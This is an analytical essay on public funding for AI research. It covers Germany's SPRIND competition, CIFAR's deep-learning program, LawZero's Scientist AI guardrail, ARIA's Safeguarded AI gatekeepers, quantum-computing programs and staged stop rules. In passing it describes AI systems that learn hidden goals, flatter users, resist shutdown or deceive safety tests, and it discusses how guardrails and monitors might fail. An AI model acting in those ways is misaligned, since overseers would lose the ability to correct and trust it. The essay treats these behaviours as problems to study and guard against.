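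SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* describes the competition as "technology- and application-agnostic" while "deliberately excluding incremental optimisations of existing architectures". That exclusion is a commitment, since it rules out proposals because of their technical approach before anyone has tested them. The jury must also judge correctly which ideas are incremental. Training language models with reinforcement learning, for example, might have looked incremental, but it accounts for much of their improvement since 2024.

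However, the exclusion makes sense because companies already spend heavily on improving the transformer, and SPRIND would add little by funding more of that work. The commitment is also milder than it sounds. The project that learns from other networks' weights still uses deep learning, and most of the others probably do too, so SPRIND is mainly looking for new architectures and training methods rather than a new paradigm.

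The competition's commercial requirements may narrow the field more. Applicants needed a clear plan for reaching the market, and the jury includes investors. A team with a good theory and no product would struggle, although its work is the kind most likely to need public money. Teams that can satisfy investors may find private money without SPRIND's help, but public grants could let them develop the science for longer before giving up control of their companies.

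### The Canadian precedent

The best-known success for this kind of funding cost far less. In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a program on neural networks to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Neural networks were then out of fashion, and few funders wanted to support them. As CIFAR (2024) recounts, the institute agreed to start the program, named Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It spent about $10 million on the program over ten years, most of it from taxpayers.

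CIFAR's money mostly gave scattered researchers a reason to meet, share results and stay in the field, rather than paying for large machines. In 2012 Hinton and two students built the vision network AlexNet. CIFAR lists among the program's work a 2013 paper by Hinton and two colleagues that applied deep networks to speech recognition. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who had also joined, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. If CIFAR's support brought deep learning forward by even a few months, the $10 million was very well spent.

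It is hard to know whether it did. The members had university posts and would probably have continued their research anyway, perhaps with fewer students and less contact with one another. They also benefited from GPUs and from photographs on the web, which had nothing to do with CIFAR. And the program is famous because it worked, so it doesn't show how often similar programs succeed.

CIFAR's patience is still instructive because AlexNet came eight years after the program began. The jury of a 24-month competition that started in 2004 would have seen interesting papers in 2006, but no company that could challenge the leaders of the field. CIFAR instead renewed its program in 2008 and 2014, and twice since, according to its *Learning in Machines & Brains*.

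Convincing trials have also become more expensive. AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, but a new method would need far more than $1 million a year to beat today's best language model. Its supporters would first have to show that a small version beats a transformer of the same size, and some methods that pass this test lose their advantage in larger systems.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

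Bengio now leads a nonprofit, LawZero, that aims to replace part of what his earlier work made possible. It opened in Montreal in June 2025 to develop a different kind of AI, mainly because it would be safer. Developers train language models to imitate text by people, who have goals and sometimes lie, and then reward the models for answers that people approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that both steps can teach a system to pursue goals its designers never chose. Flattering users is a mild example and resisting shutdown is a serious one.

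The proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true. The Predictor learns from human writing that has been put into a different form. Suppose somebody writes on a forum that a supplement cures colds. A language model learns to produce sentences like that one. Scientist AI would record that a particular person made the claim on a particular date, and then consider what might explain it, such as that the supplement works or that the writer sells it. Other evidence would make each explanation more or less likely.

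In the second part of the design, LawZero would train the Predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts come true might learn that forecasting a bank's collapse helps to cause one. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it gets no reward for bringing them about. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance.

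LawZero would first use the system as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose. Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a database. A component called the Explainer suggests facts that would matter, and the Predictor estimates that the database has a 90% chance of being a test copy and a 10% chance of holding live records. If deletion has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in the first case and an 80% chance in the second, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 8.9%.

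The guardrail compares this with the risk of doing nothing, say 1%. It uses odds, which for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*):

ln[(0.089/0.911) ÷ (0.01/0.99)] ≈ 2.3

If the operators had set a limit of 1, which allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of about 2.7, the guardrail would block the deletion.

### How good is the safety argument?

A guardrail is useless if it secretly wants the harmful action to succeed. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor:

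chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All the possible Predictors can be grouped by the size of their errors, with each weighted by how likely it is before training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

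*R* may be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. If a plan has 20 dangerous steps and a weak guardrail independently lets each one through 10% of the time, the plan succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. *C* may be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it does not directly favor dangerous Predictors.

The theorem's usefulness depends on two numbers, and nobody has measured either for a working system. Accurate Predictors are extremely rare among untrained networks, yet training finds them, so a network's rarity at the start does little to show that training won't find it. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by comparing Predictors with equally large errors. But if hidden goals made a network easier to train, *C* could be enormous. The researchers acknowledge that a network might contain such a goal-seeking process. They argue that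 it would have to show up in the network's explanations or cause many coordinated errors. This is plausible but needs experiments, and LawZero has proposed some.

Honest mistakes can also be correlated. If the guardrail has never learned to recognize a certain kind of cyberattack, it may approve all 20 steps for the same reason, and the chance of disaster is then much closer to 10% than to one in 10²⁰. The paper does not cover harm from missing data or from people who misuse an honest system. It also specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but does not provide a finished method.

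Another objection is that a good predictor is most of what somebody needs to build an agent. A simple program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action that would make the most money, then carry it out. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't prevent this use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that LawZero's researchers are now working on extensions that take actions.

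Consequence invariance may also be hard for an organization with users to maintain. Strictly applied, it bars developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well each did after release. If a laboratory withdrew a version because customers disliked its answers, and trained the next one to avoid their complaints, it would bring back some of the feedback the design is supposed to exclude.

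Scientist AI is a neural network and needs the same chips as other AI, which helps a public funder. LawZero accepted a donation of computing from Nvidia in July 2026. It proposes a different way to train and use deep learning from the one companies use now, so people could apply much of the project's equipment and expertise elsewhere if it failed. But the Predictor's weights are as hard to interpret as any other network's.

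### Two governments and one laboratory

LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped found Skype, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025. Philanthropists were willing to pay for an early test, so governments can't claim that none would have happened without public money.

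In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million. The total is about seven and a half times LawZero's initial C$40 million. It would last about 11 years at the rate of spending Bengio first expected, so most of it is evidently for growth. LawZero plans a larger research team, an office in Berlin and its own computing in Canada.

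The case for public money is stronger here than in SPRIND's competition, because most of the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to people who never pay LawZero. But Canada and Germany have backed one laboratory, with one design and one famous leader, before it has a product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favorable article, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For a small fraction of the C$300 million, the two governments could have paid several independent groups to estimate *C* and *R* in small networks and to look for cases where the theorem's conditions fail.

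The governments also want things besides safety. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) quotes Canada's AI minister praising the investment for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A data center and a Berlin office give some people a reason to defend the project even if the science disappoints, much as subcontractors had a reason to defend the Clinch River reactor. LawZero says it became a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressure, which will be harder now that two governments are its main funders.

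### The record of current methods

Supporters of alternatives used to argue that current methods would soon stop improving. In a survey for *Future of AI Research*, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Their doubts are now more useful as a record of opinion at the time than as a forecast.

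It is no longer reasonable to fund an alternative to language models on the grounds that they only repeat what they have read. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that, as a result, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is about as hard as any problem in a large and difficult class. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

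The respondents were partly right, because the survey asked about scaling existing approaches, and much of the later progress came from new ways of training. But these methods built on language models, and companies developed them without a public competition for a new paradigm. This weakens the case for public funding of alternatives that promise only greater ability. Today's leading methods may still have particular gaps. For instance, CIFAR's program now works on learning that carries over flexibly to unfamiliar situations, an area where, in CIFAR's view, machine learning still lags behind people.

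The same record strengthens the case for alternatives that promise safety, because more capable models could do more damage, but it also raises the standard an alternative has to meet. A safe system that is much less capable than language models will not replace them, so it would have to be useful alongside them, as LawZero's guardrail is supposed to be.

### Would an alternative arrive in time?

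AI is also speeding up AI research. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. The public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

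This could leave alternatives too little time. Suppose that, at the old pace, a new method needs eight years of research, as long as neural networks took from CIFAR's program to AlexNet, and companies using current methods need six years to build systems powerful enough to settle how AI develops. If AI doubles the speed of both, the companies finish in three years and the new method is ready in four, still too late. To be ready first, the new method would need a speed-up of more than 2.7 times while the companies' work only doubled in speed.

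Most alternatives probably won't get that advantage. AI helps most when a task is well specified and the results are easy to check, but a new method often has no agreed tests. Language models' training data also includes a lot of code for training transformers, but little or none for a method invented last month. Theory may be an exception, because a model that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture could also search for a counterexample to LawZero's assumptions. That search would cost far less than training a large Predictor.

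Cheaper research also makes long shots more worthwhile. If success would be worth €1 billion to the public, a trial that costs €10 million makes sense when its chance of success is above 1%. If AI reduces the cost to €1 million, the chance only needs to be above 0.1%. But research would become cheaper for companies too, and they may start testing unusual methods themselves, which would reduce what public money adds. Running a promising method at full scale would still be expensive, because AI can write the code for a training run but the run still needs chips and electricity.

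Nobody knows when decisive AI systems will arrive. If officials think there is an even chance that they will arrive before a ten-year project finishes, the project loses about half its expected value, but a cheap project with a large possible benefit could still be worth funding. Short timelines are a bigger problem for SPRIND's plan, because its winners will still have to raise their billion euros and build their laboratories after autumn 2028. LawZero's guardrail could be useful sooner if the 2027 demonstrations show that it catches dangerous actions that an ordinary language model would miss in the same role.

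## How can a program back one approach and still change course?

A government that backs a single laboratory, as Canada and Germany have done with LawZero, can limit its losses through staged funding, in which each payment depends on the results of the previous stage. It can then concentrate on one approach without risking its whole budget, provided that poor results appear early and someone acts on them.

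### What is the option to stop worth?

Suppose a program costs 100, has a 40% chance of returning 200, and otherwise returns nothing. If the government commits the full amount at once, its average result is 0.4 × 200 − 100, a loss of 20. Suppose instead that the first 10 of the 100 pays for a trial that reveals whether the approach works. The government finishes the program only if it does, so it has a 40% chance of gaining 100 and a 60% chance of losing 10. The average result is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10, a gain of 34.

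If the sponsors continue after half of the bad results, the gain falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or 7. If they continue after more than about 63% of them, the government would do better not to start.

Real trials are also sometimes wrong. The table shows the average result when a trial is equally likely to be wrong about a good approach and a bad one.

| How often the trial is right | Sponsors always obey it | Sponsors ignore half of the bad results |
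|---|---|---|
| 100% | +34 | +7 |
| 90% | +24 | +2 |
| 80% | +14 | −3 |
| 70% | +5 | −8 |

A trial that is right only 65% of the time is worthless here, because even if everyone follows its result, the program still loses slightly on average.

Even an expensive trial can be worthwhile. If a perfectly reliable answer came only after the government had spent 60 of the 100, the program would still gain 4 on average. But late results are harder to act on. With 40 left to spend and 200 to gain, continuing makes sense if the chance of success is above 20%, so a sponsor needs much less optimism to continue a half-finished project than to start one.

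### ARIA's plan for guaranteed safety

ARIA, the British research funder, committed £59 million to one approach to AI safety and changed course partway through. Its Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 and will end in 2027. ARIA's April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), describes the original design. Experts would write a mathematical description of how something such as an electricity grid behaves, called a world model, and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A computer would then check a proof that, if the world model is right, an AI system's actions meet the specification.

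For example, a water tank might be 10 meters deep, with a specification that it must never overflow. The world model assumes that the water rises by at most 1 meter an hour when the drain is shut, and that opening the drain always lowers it. A controller checks the level every hour and opens the drain if the water is above 8 meters. If the level is 8 meters or less, it can't be above 9 an hour later, and if it is between 8 and 9, it falls. Because the same reasoning applies every hour, a checker has to consider only one hour to prove that a tank that starts below 9 meters never goes above 9 in any future the world model allows.

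For a power grid, the controller might be a neural network, and its proof might be far too complicated for people to find. ARIA wanted a powerful AI to search for both inside a secure facility, where it could not act on the world directly. A small, reliable program would reject any faulty proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Operators would use a controller only if its proof passed, with a more cautious backup ready to take over. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper. When the world model involved chance, the gatekeeper would reject plans whose probability of harm might exceed a set limit.

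### Objections to such guarantees

The water tank also shows this design's main weakness. If a storm raises the water by 3 meters an hour, a level of 7.5 meters becomes 10.5 before the controller's next reading. The proof is still valid, but the tank overflows because the world model was wrong. ARIA's answer is to include uncertainty in the model, let experts inspect it, and keep comparing it with new measurements. This would work well for a tank if somebody noticed the unusual rain in time, but less well against an attacker looking for situations the model left out.

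Somebody also has to write the specification that a proof is checked against. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make proofs so easy to produce that the hard part becomes stating what to prove. ARIA funds tools to help people write and check specifications, and it limits its guarantees to particular uses, where engineers can often say what must not happen. This approach is sensible, but nobody knows how to write a specification for a general-purpose assistant that advises millions of people.

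ARIA itself raised the objection that training a provably safe system "wouldn't be economically competitive", even if someone could specify safety. It planned to answer this by experiment, using AI assistants to make the modeling cheaper and requiring certified systems to outperform uncertified ones on real tasks.

Even a successful gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems it checks. A company could still release a powerful AI without one, so ARIA originally hoped that its demonstrations would lead to an international agreement to use gatekeepers.

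### Canceling an £18 million award

ARIA originally planned to spend £18 million, about 30% of the budget, on adapting leading AI models to this work, and to give it all to one nonprofit. It first offered up to £1 million in total to as many as five teams, which had three and a half months to prepare full proposals. ARIA warned in its call that it might "fund zero teams" if none was convincing.

In June 2025 ARIA invited applications, due October 1, for the main award in a second call (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). Applicants had to propose a measure of progress for each technical objective and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it. They also had to predict how much the scores would rise over two years, allowing for general progress in AI, and raise at least £3.6 million from other funders.

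ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 ARIA interview, David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete showed the same trend across the last four or five models. Dalrymple concluded that companies would soon develop many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for.

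Close to the application deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose nobody. The officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

ARIA had therefore spent at most £1 million of the £19 million it had planned for this work. But the decisive information came from the companies' progress, not from the first phase. If ARIA had already signed a milestone-based contract, like those in the American fusion program, it might have had to keep paying a team that met its targets even after commercial models had made the work unnecessary. A stop rule based only on the project's own results wouldn't account for progress elsewhere.

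The decision was quick, though the evidence for it was not conclusive. METR's tests mostly involved software, and a model that programs well may not be able to describe a power grid. The decision also hurt applicants, who had been preparing proposals of 30 to 50 pages and looking for outside funding.

ARIA could stop easily partly because the program kept the £18 million instead of returning it to the Treasury, and nobody had to close a laboratory.

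### What the new plan kept

Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, set out a revised plan in May 2026. As she explains in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA moved the £18 million into its toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also gave up on early international agreement about gatekeepers, which had become less likely, and focused on making society harder to damage.

| | Original plan | Plan of May 2026 |
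|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that powerful AI can work under guarantees, and build agreement on gatekeepers | Make important systems more secure and reliable |
| AI models | £18 million to adapt them | Use the models companies develop |
| Applications | Physical systems such as energy, transport and health care | Cybersecurity first, then physical systems |
| Method | World models, specifications and checked proofs | The same |

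ARIA has good reasons to keep formal verification. Ammann points to an earlier DARPA program in which experts attacked a helicopter and other systems with formally verified components, and the verified software held up. Proofs took far too much work for large systems, but AI may now be able to do that work.

The new plan also includes a narrower bet on what Ammann calls "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine. Electronic circuits, flowcharts and probability models can all be drawn as diagrams of objects joined according to rules. ARIA hopes that one mathematical language can describe them all, so that an engineer could combine a battery model with a weather model and still prove things about the result. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for most commercial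 databases.

Japan's planners had a similar hope when they chose one logic language to connect their applications to their machines. ARIA's choice is easier to reverse because it involves no special hardware and the toolkit will generally be open source. But by May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the toolkit's money. Ammann's list of questions to revisit includes whether leading AI models will stay steerable through 2030, but not whether category theory is the right foundation. ARIA could still set a test for that foundation, such as whether engineers build a correct model faster with the new language than with existing ones.

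The remaining money is more flexible. On the *Safeguarded AI* program website, ARIA invites teams to build secure software in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may decide to fund none.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem provided the best evidence so far on ARIA's larger bet. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken experts 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

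Programmers usually look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A 10-byte input has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values, so testing them all at a million per second would take about 38 billion years. Claude's proofs cover every input up to a much larger size.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody could read that much, but a proof checker can process it. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker rejects anything invalid and the model has to try again.

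The result supports ARIA's decision to cancel the £18 million award, because a company's general-purpose model learned to do much of the proof writing almost a year before the toolkit was originally due. It is also now less clear how much the toolkit will add, because existing methods may be good enough for ordinary software. ARIA's case for the toolkit is stronger for physical systems, chance and neural networks, which are harder to model than a computer program.

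The proofs are also limited in ways that matter for AI safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover inputs under 64 megabytes, at 239 places where test programs feed data into the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. They show that a program will finish without crashing, making a memory error or failing one of its own checks. The program could still produce the wrong output, such as an upside-down image.

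"Never crashes" is an unusually easy specification to write, and engineers know exactly how a chip should behave. It is harder to specify how an AI system should advise people. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that even in cybersecurity, lower-risk projects should keep to widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and that funders should also support measures that can protect larger systems sooner. So although the 123 libraries are strong evidence that AI can produce proofs with little effort, they only weakly support the claim that ARIA can extend those proofs to the systems it cares about most.

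### Two ways to fund quantum computing

Quantum computing lets us compare backing one design with testing many. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the two, and should be much faster at some calculations in chemistry and physics. Engineers can make qubits from several things, including atoms, electric circuits and particles of light, and nobody knows which will work best.

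Australia backed one approach to quantum computing, which uses particles of light. In April 2024, its national government and the state of Queensland announced A$940 million (about US$620 million) in equity, grants and loans for the company PsiQuantum. Each government provides about half, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Delivering a Future Made in Australia with 400 new technology jobs*. PsiQuantum agreed to build its computer near Brisbane and have the site running by the end of 2027, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Australia Bets Big on PsiQuantum*.

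The government had not held a competition when PsiQuantum submitted its proposal in November 2022. In August 2023, while already negotiating with the company, officials confidentially approached 21 quantum computing companies to see what else was available. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Post Implementation Review* (2025) found that the officials rated the replies from "Highly Competitive" to "Not Competitive" but did not write down what the ratings meant until they had finished the assessments. Their plan also didn't specify what they would do if a rival scored well.

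The auditors still judged the process appropriate overall. They noted that officials had taken technical, legal and commercial advice, and that PsiQuantum must meet conditions before it can draw on the money. But this was the department's own audit, and it did not assess the quality of the technical advice or how officials managed the contracts. Officials planned to "accept the risk without additional controls" for every project risk they rated medium or higher.

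In early 2026 the site at Brisbane Airport was still vacant, according to Nundah News' *$940M Quantum Computer Project at Brisbane Airport Faces Delays* (2026). PsiQuantum has since started construction (The Next Web, *PsiQuantum breaks ground in Australia*), but its 2027 target now looks difficult to meet.

DARPA, the Pentagon agency that ran Strategic Computing, took the other approach. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative asks whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computing is worth more than it costs. DARPA lists these stages and the companies taking part on October 8, 2026:

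| Stage | The company's task | Most it can receive | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a plausible design | $1 million | 2 |
| B | Plan the research, its risks and the prototypes needed | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Help a government team test whether the design can be built and will work | $300 million | 6 |

DARPA has assessed more than 20 companies since 2024. The six in the final stage all use different kinds of qubit. They include PsiQuantum and Diraq, a Sydney company that makes qubits on silicon chips. If DARPA has the money, it lets every company with a good enough design advance, whereas SPRIND's competition in Germany sets the maximum number of survivors beforehand. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) puts DARPA's new funding for the final stage at about $200 million, on top of more than $650 million it had already invested in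 such companies.

DARPA thinks at least one company will probably succeed, because the obstacles differ between technologies. If each of the six had an independent 15% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 62%. Their chances aren't entirely independent, though. Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, reports that Microsoft, another of the six, will supply Atom Computing with error-correcting codes, so a flaw in those codes could harm both.

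Australia wanted a computer, jobs and a company headquarters, while DARPA mainly wants to find out what is possible. Australia's shares in PsiQuantum could also become valuable if the company succeeds. DARPA has more money, since Australia's whole package would pay for only two companies at the maximum funding for DARPA's final stage.

But Australia could have afforded the earlier stages. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* announced 11 companies for the second stage in November 2025. Paying all 11 the full $15 million for their plans would have cost $165 million, about a quarter of the Australian package, and Australia could then have chosen a company with much better information. It could still make later payments to PsiQuantum depend on DARPA's results, if the contracts and the US government allow it.

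### Stopping when success is hard to measure

DARPA set one test in advance for every quantum computer design, although it will have to estimate what a computer's work is worth. A fixed test is riskier for AI safety. Suppose a funder promises to continue a project if its method detects 90% of the deceptive models that researchers have built to test it. The method might reach 90% by recognizing how those models were trained, and miss a model that learned to deceive on its own.

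A funder can roughly estimate a test's accuracy by planting flaws. Suppose it hides 20 flaws in a piece of software, and a team of attackers finds 15 of them, plus 3 that nobody knew about. If the team also finds 75% of unknown flaws, there were originally about 4, and about 1 remains. That assumption is reasonable for common programming errors, but a dangerous AI system's flaws may look nothing like the planted ones.

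Comparing a method with cheaper alternatives is often easier than measuring safety directly. An institute might spend two years developing a monitor that examines a network's internals, then compare it with an ordinary language model that reads what the system writes. If the expensive monitor catches nothing that the language model misses, the institute has a good reason to stop, even though it can't say how much either method improves safety. ARIA used similar reasoning when it decided that companies would develop what it needed anyway. But both monitors may miss the same danger, so equal scores don't show that the cheaper one can be trusted.

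Outside judges are hard to find in a small field. The Australian auditors describe the country's quantum sector as "small and well connected", and officials had to get technical advice without creating conflicts of interest. Another office in DARPA's own department has conditionally agreed to lend PsiQuantum about $150 million, so a negative verdict from DARPA on the company could be embarrassing. In AI safety, many of the people who understand a method well work for AI companies or have built their careers on a rival method. A funder could ask those specialists whether the results are correct, and ask engineers from another field, such as aviation safety, whether the results justify more money.

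Reusable tools reduce the loss when a project ends. ARIA's toolkit could still help programmers if gatekeepers never become common. But the prospect of reusable tools also gives sponsors an excuse never to end a project. In safety research, other people may also use the tools in ways the funder didn't intend. ARIA expects AI companies to train their next models on its verification problems, which Dalrymple considers good for both sides because the models will get better at proofs. The models may also get better at other things, and ARIA has no way to limit the benefits to safety.

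Someone must also have the authority to stop. ARIA's director and two senior colleagues had that authority, so they could act within days. However, they were changing the method of a program they still believed in. Someone less attached to formal verification would be better placed to decide whether ARIA should continue with it at all.

A manager who can stop projects quickly can also end good research too soon. In the earlier example, a manager who acted on every bad result but also canceled half of the approaches that would have worked would reduce the average gain from 34 to 12. The danger is greater in safety research, where a good project may show little for years and a manager can easily mistake slow progress for failure. Before each stage, the manager and researchers should write down what a sound project would achieve by the end of it, so that slow progress counts against a project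 only if they had expected faster progress.
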